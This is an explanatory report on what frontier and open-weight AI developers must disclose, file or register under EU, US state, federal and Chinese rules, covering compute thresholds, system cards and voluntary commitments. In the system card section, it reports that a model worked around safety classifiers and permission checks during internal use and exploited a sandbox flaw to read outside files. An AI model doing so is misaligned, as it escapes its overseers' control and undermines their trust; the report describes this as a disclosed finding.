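# What AI developers must disclose or register before releasing a frontier or open-weight model

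## Kinds of disclosure and which models are covered

Rules on releasing AI models require developers to disclose information about a powerful model, to the public or to an authority, before or at release. Depending on the jurisdiction, the developer publishes a report, sends documents confidentially, adds its name to a register or lets officials test the model. The European Union has applied such duties since August 2025 and California since January 2026. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. China reviews models before public launch, while the US federal government asks for early access but does not require it.

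Much of the American legislation borrows from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. But its threshold for identifying powerful models is still the reference point for most state bills, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

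A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time, though each law defines the term in its own way. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its developer has released the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It is not necessarily fully open-source, because the developer may keep the code and training data private or forbid commercial use in the licence.

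"General-purpose AI model" is the EU's legal term for a model that can do a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their products. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can produce language, or images or video from text. This test is rough and has exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech doesn't qualify even if its training took 10^24 operations, because it does one narrow job.

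### What counts as a release

Duties under the EU's AI Act depend on "placing on the market", which means making a model available in the Union for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. The European Commission's examples include offering a model through an API (an interface for sending requests to a model on the developer's machines), a cloud service, a chatbot or a mobile app, or as a copy on a customer's own servers. Uploading weights to a public repository also counts, and the developer who uploads them, not the site that hosts them, is the legally responsible provider. A developer that supplies a model only outside the EU can stay out of scope by clearly excluding use in the Union. If a customer builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, the customer becomes the provider.

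The same list also includes models used only internally, if the processes they are used in are essential to a product or service for third parties or affect people's rights in the Union. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, therefore warns companies not to assume that in-house use exempts them.

California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Sharing it mainly for development or evaluation does not count, so a developer can give an unreleased model to an outside tester without having to publish a report yet. A preview for a few paying customers is not exempt, since the definition sets no minimum number of users. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures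 Act* has nearly the same wording but adds research to the exempt purposes. In China, by contrast, launching a service to the public triggers the filing duty.

Publishing weights meets both the European and the Californian definition. It is also the only form of release that a developer cannot undo, because a developer can switch off an API but cannot recall files that others have copied. An authority that wants information about an open-weight model in time to affect its release must therefore ask before the weights are published.

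Models also change after release. The European Commission treats all of a developer's work on its own model, from the start of the large pre-training run (the first and most general stage of training) onward, as work on the same model, and expects the developer to keep the documentation up to date. California instead requires a new report for a "substantially modified version". In their safety frameworks (standing documents on how they handle severe risks), the largest developers explain how they decide whether a change is substantial.

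### Five things an authority can ask for

The table runs from the lightest requirement to the heaviest, judged by how firm a hold each gives the authority over the release.

| Requirement | Who sees the information | Who checks it | Must release wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Anyone | Nobody beforehand; readers and investigators afterwards | Only until the document is online |
| Confidential submission | The authority | The authority, if it chooses to | At most until the developer has sent the document |
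| Registration | The authority, and often the public in part | The authority, mainly for completeness | Until the entry is on file |
| Access for testing | Officials or outside evaluators | The testers, on the model itself | For the agreed test period, if there is one |
| Approval | The authority | The authority, which must be satisfied | Until the authority consents |

A developer must publish California's transparency report on its website before or at the same time as deployment, but no official has to read it first. According to the text in AGORA, the developer may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security if it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the unredacted version for five years. Some of the report may therefore remain in the developer's files, where neither the public nor the state reads it.

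Developers can write more freely in confidential submissions because competitors and attackers will not see them. Large developers in California send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law. In the EU, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers keep technical documentation and provide it on request to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. Neither arrangement requires an official's approval before release.

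Registration may require very little information. From January 1, 2027, no large developer may deploy a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. The statute requires the statement to include the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, but nothing about what a model can do or how the developer tested it. The state then publishes a list of the companies that have filed. Such a requirement can delay a release and still give officials less information than a published report would.

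Access for testing lets the authority examine the model itself rather than relying only on the developer's account of it. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, sets out a voluntary version. The Congressional Research Service describes a 30-day window in which the government can examine a new model before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. In the EU, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models before release.

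Approval is the strictest requirement because the authority can refuse it. The Congressional Research Service reads the American order as not requiring licensing or preclearance. China's filing procedure, in which the authority reviews a model or service before its public launch, is much closer to approval.

Any of these kinds of document may contain descriptions, attestations or both. A description reports what a developer did or found, such as testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. An attestation is a formal statement that something is true, and the signer can be penalised if it is false. For example, the Illinois General Assembly requires the lead auditor to certify the results of the yearly audit report by signing it, and sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for a developer that leaves false information in its disclosure statement.

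California does not require a signature on the transparency report, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This makes an ordinary description somewhat like an attestation, though the ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Vague wording protects a developer more than that exception does, because a claim like "We tested the model extensively" is hard to prove false. Naming the test, the model version and the date makes the claim much easier to check.

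### Training compute as the trigger

Most of these laws define which models they cover by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing an earlier, stricter bill, notes that compute is a practical measure because fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, a developer can estimate it before building the model, and the operators of computing facilities may be able to verify it from outside.

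A rule of thumb gives the amount for a language model:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters (the weights used to process each piece of text), and D is the number of training tokens (the word fragments the model reads during training). The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations. N counts only active parameters because some designs use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token. In a "dense" model every parameter is active, and for such models the European Commission gives the same formula with the total number of parameters.

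Llama 3.1 405B, a dense open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to published figures.

C = 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about 380 times the 10^23 at which the EU normally starts to treat a model as general-purpose, and nearly four times the 10^25 above which it presumes "systemic risk", its category for large-scale harm from the most capable models. It is 38 percent of the 10^26 threshold for a frontier model in California, New York and Illinois. The European Commission allows a 30 percent error in such estimates, which gives a range of 2.7 to 4.9 × 10^25 here, still above the EU's systemic-risk threshold and below the three states' frontier threshold. Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

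Training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the model's size. Among the examples in the European Commission's guidelines, a model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train because its developer used 36 trillion tokens. Another with 3.8 billion parameters was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens and took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold. A developer can also calculate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. In one such example, 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s at half of peak speed come to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

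The legal totals include more computing than the rule of thumb, which covers only a single run over the training data. AGORA's text of the Californian law also counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications. The European Commission also counts the computing used to generate private synthetic training data, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count all 100. The sum excludes safety tests and failed experiments.

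It is uncertain how many models the thresholds cover. According to CSIS, in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, the three above 10^26, all date from 2025, so the count probably reflects how little developers publish more than how few large models exist. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

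Regulators largely depend on developers for these numbers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the three jurisdictions it examines has an independent technical mechanism for verifying that a reported figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. The California report counts external checking by facility operators as an advantage of compute, but such checking is so far only a possibility.

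### Why compute is an imperfect proxy

The laws use training compute as a proxy for what a model can do, but it has become a less reliable one since legislators chose their thresholds. One cause is reasoning at run time. A developer can let a finished model work longer on each question and get better answers without adding to the training total. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names run-time reasoning and reinforcement learning as two developments that have become more important relative to pre-training. A count of pre-training compute alone would miss reinforcement learning, but California's count includes it. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the existing threshold regimes and found none that bases an obligation on run-time compute.

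Distillation can also keep a capable model below a compute threshold. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model acquires much of the large one's skill at a fraction of the cost. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the small model's total includes the compute used to produce those outputs, if they are not public, but need not include the compute used to train the large model. An early version of New York's law explicitly covered distilled models. Legislators dropped the reference, and CSIS suspects they realized it would miss small, powerful models made in other ways.

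Efficiency gains also cause a fixed threshold to miss models it was meant to catch, because better methods yield the same capability from less computing. As training budgets grow, the threshold also catches models that are no longer near the frontier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the doubling time of frontier training compute at about six months. At that rate, the frontier moves from 10^25 to 10^26 in about 20 months, which is often less time than a legislature needs to amend a statute. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update its threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so.

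*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises against using training compute alone, but says it may still work best as a cheap first filter for developers that deserve a closer look. EU law comes close to this approach, because 10^25 operations creates only a presumption, which a developer can try to rebut. The American state laws make 10^26 part of the definition itself, so they don't cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however capable it proves to be.

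### Other ways to draw the line

Revenue is the simplest supplement to a compute threshold. California reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates. Revenue is easy to audit and the threshold spares small companies, but it tracks the ability to handle paperwork and has no direct link to danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes generic developer-level thresholds as undesirable, and the statute that followed uses one only in addition to the compute threshold. Laws can also use spending as a threshold. A Michigan bill that CSIS examined would cover developers that spent over $5 million on computing for a model and over $100 million on such models in a year.

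Tested capability is the criterion closest to what the laws are about. But developers can't test a model before it exists, whereas they can budget its computing in advance. California's yearly review of its definitions must consider whether developers can tell in advance that a model will be covered, and whether outsiders could verify that it is.

An authority can also designate a model. The European Commission may designate models below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, which lets it cover small but unusually capable models but makes it somewhat harder for developers to predict which models will be covered. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified benchmark of their ability to carry out cyberattacks and defend against them. Developers cannot run that benchmark themselves, so the order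 has agencies design a process, described in Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, that lets developers ask the government whether a model still under development would qualify.

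## System cards and voluntary commitments

Frontier developers published safety documents well before any law required them. The main one is the system card, also called a model card, which describes a model, its tests and its safeguards. Developers normally post it online when they release the model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, and *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) still uses their proposal as its baseline. California now requires a public report on some models, but the longest cards include much that no law requires.

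### Inside one card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is more than 200 pages long. The two models have the same weights. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block risky requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted users.

| Part of the card | Pages | Main contents |
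|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 3 | Training data, crowd workers, who ran the tests |
| Catastrophic risks | 31 | Help with chemical and biological weapons, automation of AI research |
| Cybersecurity | 14 | Finding and exploiting software flaws, strength of the safeguards |
| Harmful requests | 18 | Child safety, self-harm, political bias, elections |
| Agentic safety | 13 | Misuse of the model as an agent, resistance to instructions hidden in web pages or files |
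| Alignment | 49 | Deception, evasion of oversight, misbehaviour during internal use |
| Model welfare | 27 | The model's apparent attitude to its own circumstances |
| Capabilities | 40 | Benchmark scores |

The biology pages show how a developer draws a conclusion from test results. Under Anthropic's policy, a model reaches the first threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical degree make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new type.

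Specialists planned attacks with the model's help and rated its contribution from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long automated virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. In another test, it had to design DNA fragments that would evade screening by companies that make DNA to order. It met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens.

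Anthropic concluded that the model may have reached CB-1 but has not reached CB-2. It based the CB-2 conclusion on judgements about the model's weaknesses, such as a lack of original ideas and a habit of presenting overoptimistic plans, rather than on a decisive score. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards in detail, makes the same complaint about the card for the next version, released in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he agrees that the newer model falls short of CB-2 but asks what result would have counted as reaching it.

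Some of the card's findings are unflattering to Anthropic. The company reports that, in rare cases during internal use, its monitoring detected Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. An outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed test environment, to read files outside it. Citing recent incidents, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low".

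### What the card leaves out, and who did the testing

The account of training takes up less than a page. It describes the data as a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, and it explains how website owners can block Anthropic's crawler. It does not give the number of training tokens or parameters. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* lists similar gaps for the earlier Fable 5: parameter count, architecture, training data and methods. An outsider therefore cannot use the formula C = 6 × N × D to estimate the training compute of these models, or work out which legal thresholds they cross.

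Anthropic also withholds much of its evidence on how far AI is speeding up its own research. The card refers readers to a risk report from August, but the public version has many of the relevant measurements blacked out.

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house. The main outside check on the model's ability to do AI research came from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR relied mainly on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran three tests of its own, using ten business days of access to the model. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but stated that it had not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. The card prints METR's findings at length.

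Anthropic writes its own threshold for automated research and decides when the evidence meets it, and the limits of this arrangement became visible in November. One of the threshold's two tests is whether AI has dramatically accelerated progress, which the company checks by looking for a sustained doubling of its pace. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3, days before the release of version 5.2. Anthropic's system card for that version still treated the threshold as not crossed, and Mowshowitz objected. On November 10, a day after the release, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

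### What comes with open weights

DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer of open-weight models, released V4-Pro in August 2026, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of 28 models from nine developers. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can count its parameters and inspect its architecture, details that Anthropic withholds. DeepSeek has also been fairly open about training. For V3, released in December 2024, it reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute.

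Safety information has been slower to appear. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 available for download in January 2025. It added details about the model's safety and training data during peer review for the journal *Nature*, which published the paper that September, eight months after the model's release.

Open-weight developers generally disclose too little about their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a separate safety card for such models. On the card, the developer would report facts that nobody can determine from the weights: which other models supplied training data or feedback, which kinds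 of safety training the developer used, and what share of the AI-generated feedback people checked.

System cards and voluntary commitments matter more for an open-weight model than for Claude. Anthropic runs the classifiers that guard Fable 5.1 on machines it controls, so they protect every user's session. A company that downloads DeepSeek's weights gets only the model's safety training, unless it adds its own safeguards.

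### The promises behind the practice

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to have their own staff and outsiders test each model for dangerous behaviour before release, a practice known as red-teaming, and to publish a report on each significant new model's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than the best at the time, and the White House set up no body to check whether the companies kept them.

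Nine more companies joined over the following year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) later scored all sixteen using only public evidence. The average score was a little over half of the available points. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, though some of them may have had good security that they never described publicly. The White House returned to voluntary promises with a Joint Commitment in October 2026.

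The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, are more demanding about dangerous models. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more followed, among them developers from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to assess risks before deploying a model and to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Signatories were to publish a safety framework explaining these measures by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

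The Seoul text calls for companies to be open about how they carry out these promises, but it does not specify a report on each model. Companies may withhold information that would increase risk, or sensitive commercial information if the harm of revealing it would outweigh the public benefit. No authority enforces the text. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had none.

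*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the frameworks criterion by criterion. One company received 75 percent for its commitment to share evaluation results. It had promised to publish information about a model's capabilities, evaluations and risk classification while protecting commercially sensitive details. The score measures the quality of the promise, and whether the company keeps it only becomes clear when it releases a model.

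The third set of promises comes from the G7's Hiroshima Process, which produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. Under the code, developers should publish a transparency report on every significant new release. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting framework to show how developers apply the code. The framework is a seven-part questionnaire on subjects such as risk assessment, security and governance. Twenty organisations answered in the first round. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them. The questionnaire covers an organisation as a whole, so a developer need not complete a new one before releasing a model.

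### Late and missing cards

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, and published a six-page model card 22 days later, on April 16. A fuller version followed at the end of the month. In August, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. Google had called the March release experimental, and the dispute was partly about whether such a release counted. California's later definition of deployment leaves less room for this argument.

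xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, without a card, and researchers at rival laboratories criticised it publicly. The card appeared on August 20, six weeks after the model. xAI published its finished safety framework the same day, having missed its own deadline of May 10.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. Under a voluntary system, the developer decides which models get a card, and no one else has the power to overrule that decision.

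By September 2026, most frontier models came with some mix of benchmark results, safety evaluations and system cards, according to Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*. Developers of image and video generators disclose less. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) reviewed the public documents of 14 widely used generators for tests related to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public card. Google's Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1 had cards, but these reported no evaluation specifically on children, explicit content or CSAM. Only the cards for OpenAI's Sora models had sections dedicated to the subject. The review covered only public documents, so a developer with no card may still have safeguards.

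Even a card published on time can change later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 came out on June 9, and Anthropic listed corrections two days later. Most were small, such as fixes to wrong model names on charts, but Anthropic also changed its description of the safeguards on using the model to develop other frontier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on September 3. Six days later, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training and added an important warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. Both companies recorded their revisions in public change logs.

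### Measuring disclosure

The most systematic measure of what developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have produced since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a company's flagship model, 30 the model itself and 36 its distribution and use. One indicator is whether the developer discloses the compute used in the final training run. Another is whether it measures how much the training data overlaps with the test questions, since overlap can inflate a model's scores. No company disclosed enough to satisfy the overlap indicator.

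The team asked companies to submit their own reports. For six companies that did not, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the team collected public information. It used AI agents for part of this work, and researchers checked the agents' findings by hand.

| Group | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
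| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31. OpenAI lost 14 points and Anthropic lost 5.

The fall in the average score probably exaggerates the decline in transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) set stricter criteria for several indicators than the 2024 edition and covered a different group of companies. In 2024 every company had also supplied its own report, which tends to raise scores. But some of the decline is real. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the compute used to train its model (6 × 10^23 FLOP) and the energy consumed. In 2025 it disclosed neither, although its total score was among the highest.

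Scores varied widely among companies that publish their models' weights. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Wan and colleagues attribute most of this variation to how much each company cares about transparency. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large developers, all ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that such companies want to avoid a bad score but gain little from a very good one.

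*AI Transparency Atlas* found a similar imbalance in a broader set of 100 model cards. Technical categories appeared in more than 90 percent of the cards, while safety-critical ones often appeared in fewer than half. The long cards from Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore a poor guide to what a typical developer publishes.

### Is voluntary publication enough?

Speed is one argument for leaving publication to developers. A company can report on a new danger as soon as its researchers have a test for it, whereas a legislature may need years to require that reporting. Anthropic's September card covers a topic few lawmakers would have thought to ask about: how well the model can control what it writes in its visible reasoning, which affects whether people can monitor it.

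Developers can also drop tests that have stopped being useful. Anthropic plans to retire the DNA-screening test because it increasingly doubts that the results show whether the designs would work in a laboratory. A statute requiring that specific test might have kept it in use for years. But a less scrupulous company could use the same freedom to drop a test because the results were embarrassing, and readers would have only the company's explanation.

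Voluntary disclosure can also reach areas that the frontier laws do not cover. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, with a model card that gave evaluation details. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, argue that this gave platforms the information they need to use such a system well. Platforms had previously relied on a few classifiers whose makers were reluctant to publish evidence of how well they worked. But calls for that evidence had gone unanswered until OpenAI chose to publish evidence for its own classifier.

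System cards are selective, and this is a more serious problem than their length suggests. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its own earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A customer choosing between companies needs to compare models from different developers, which Campsie and colleagues found hard to do. Developers often test different things, and when they report the same benchmark, they may use different versions, tools or settings.

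Google and xAI faced criticism in 2025 for breaking their promises, but neither had to withdraw its model or pay a fine. A legal duty could set a deadline for publication and include a penalty for missing it. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the most opaque subjects, including training data and compute, and think policymakers should consider stepping in.

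However, a deadline would not make a card's contents verifiable. Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, points out that outsiders cannot confirm that a published test used the system on offer, or that the record of the test is complete. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Tang (2026) compares this with operating systems, whose components now normally each have a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. An open-weight developer can already publish a hash of the exact weights it tested, so anyone can check whether their own copy matches, but users of a closed model have no file to check.

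## The European Union: documentation, notification and model reports

The EU's AI Act requires developers to provide some of the information that system cards contain, and the European Commission can fine those that don't. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Most of the resulting documents are confidential. The public gets a summary of the training data and sometimes a shortened safety report, while the fuller documents go to the AI Office or to business customers.

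### Duties for every general-purpose model

The duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model is normally not a provider. According to the European Commission, it becomes one only if its changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and few customers would use that much for fine-tuning. A company that did would have to document only its own changes and the new training data.

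A provider first prepares technical documentation, which the AI Office can request. The current legal text, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, refers to an annex for the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training and testing process, the origin of the data, the training compute and the energy used. The provider hands over this documentation only when the AI Office asks for it, so a model can be on sale for months before any official reads it.

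Downstream providers, the companies that build their own products on the model, receive separate, shorter documents. These cover the model's intended tasks, its architecture and number of parameters, the inputs it accepts, instructions for integration, and the type and origin of the training data. They should enable these companies to understand the model's limitations and meet their own duties under the Act. The required information does not include training compute or energy use. The same provision protects trade secrets, so a developer has grounds to resist a request for exact figures.

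The developer also needs a copyright policy. EU law lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the rights holder has reserved its rights, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. The policy must explain how the developer finds and respects such reservations. The Act does not require the developer to publish the policy.

The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data. The Commission adopted a template for this summary in July 2025. In its announcement, republished by Malta's data-protection authority (IDPC) as *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, the Commission promised "a comprehensive overview of the data used to train a model". The developer must name the large public datasets it used and state whether it licensed private data, used its own customers'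 data or generated synthetic data. If it scraped the web, it must identify its crawlers and list the top 10 percent of domains by the amount of content taken. Small companies can list 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The developer must also describe how it handled copyright reservations and removed illegal content.

The summary is much less precise about quantities. For text, the developer ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Models trained on 11 trillion and 36 trillion tokens would fall in the same range, so the summary is little help in estimating training compute. The developer also does not list individual works, so a newspaper may learn that a developer scraped its site heavily, but not which articles it used for training.

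Developers based outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the Union, by written mandate, before release. The representative verifies that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. Developers of open-source models do not have to appoint a representative or prepare either set of documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk.

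Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models they placed on the market before August 2, 2025 into compliance, so Meta still has eight months for Llama 3.1 405B. In its guidelines, the Commission says it does not expect developers to retrain these models. A developer that can no longer recover information about the training data, or could do so only with disproportionate effort, can disclose and justify the gap.

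### Models with systemic risk

A developer must notify the European Commission of any model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk. The Commission's *Article 52* page gives the deadline as two weeks after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". The second condition usually applies first, because the Commission's guidelines expect developers to estimate total training compute before a large training run. The AI Office should therefore learn about a model months before release, before there is a finished model to test.

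With the notification, the developer may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. It has to show that, as an exception, the model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other specific reason. The extra duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end on the day the developer is notified of the decision. This procedure will probably matter more as the frontier moves further beyond the 10^25 threshold.

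The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The criteria include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the data, benchmark results, the number of users and market impact, which counts as high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

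The extra duties themselves take up only a few lines, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page reproduces. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

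The Code of Practice, not Article 55, specifies how thorough a developer's evaluation must be and what to send the AI Office before release.

### The framework and the Model Report

The Code is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Independent experts drafted it and the Commission published it in July 2025. Two of its chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all developers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The chapter sets out ten commitments, two of which require developers to produce the main documents (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025).

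One is the safety framework. The developer defines tiers of risk, mostly by what a model can do, and explains which safeguards it will apply at each tier. It also says when it expects a model to exceed the highest tier reached so far, and decides in advance what level of risk it will accept. Every developer has to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

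The framework must also name who is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides this into risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The Commission published the report in October, when developers had been working under the Code for more than a year. The report describes this measure as the one that most needed clarification, so it includes a detailed checklist.

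METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the Code but also on California's SB 53. A company could adapt a single document like this to both sets of rules.

Each Model Report covers one model and describes its architecture, capabilities, training and intended behavior, including which requests it should refuse. The developer must also justify the decision to release the model, explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable, what safety margin it allowed, and under what conditions the reasoning would no longer hold. The report also includes evaluation results, a description of the safeguards, any reports by outside evaluators, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples let officials read what the model wrote instead of relying on a score.

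Anthropic's system cards contain much of this information, but a confidential Model Report can also include details of a dangerous test or a security weakness. Under the Code, the developer should also state the conditions that would overturn its conclusion. This comes close to addressing Mowshowitz's complaint about Anthropic's CB-2 threshold.

To illustrate the deadlines, suppose a developer with no existing framework decides on March 1, 2027 to train a model using 4 × 10^25 FLOP and plans to release it on September 1.

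| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | March 15 |
| Adopt the framework (within four weeks of notifying) | April 12 |
| Give the AI Office the framework (within five business days) | April 19 |
| Give the AI Office the Model Report | September 1, the day of release |
| Give it the full report, if the developer sent an interim one on time | September 22 |

The last row is an exception meant to speed up releases. If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may take up to 15 more business days to submit the full report. The interim version must still contain the reasons for going ahead with the release. Officials may therefore have known about the model since March but not receive the evidence for its safety until the day customers start using it, or three weeks later.

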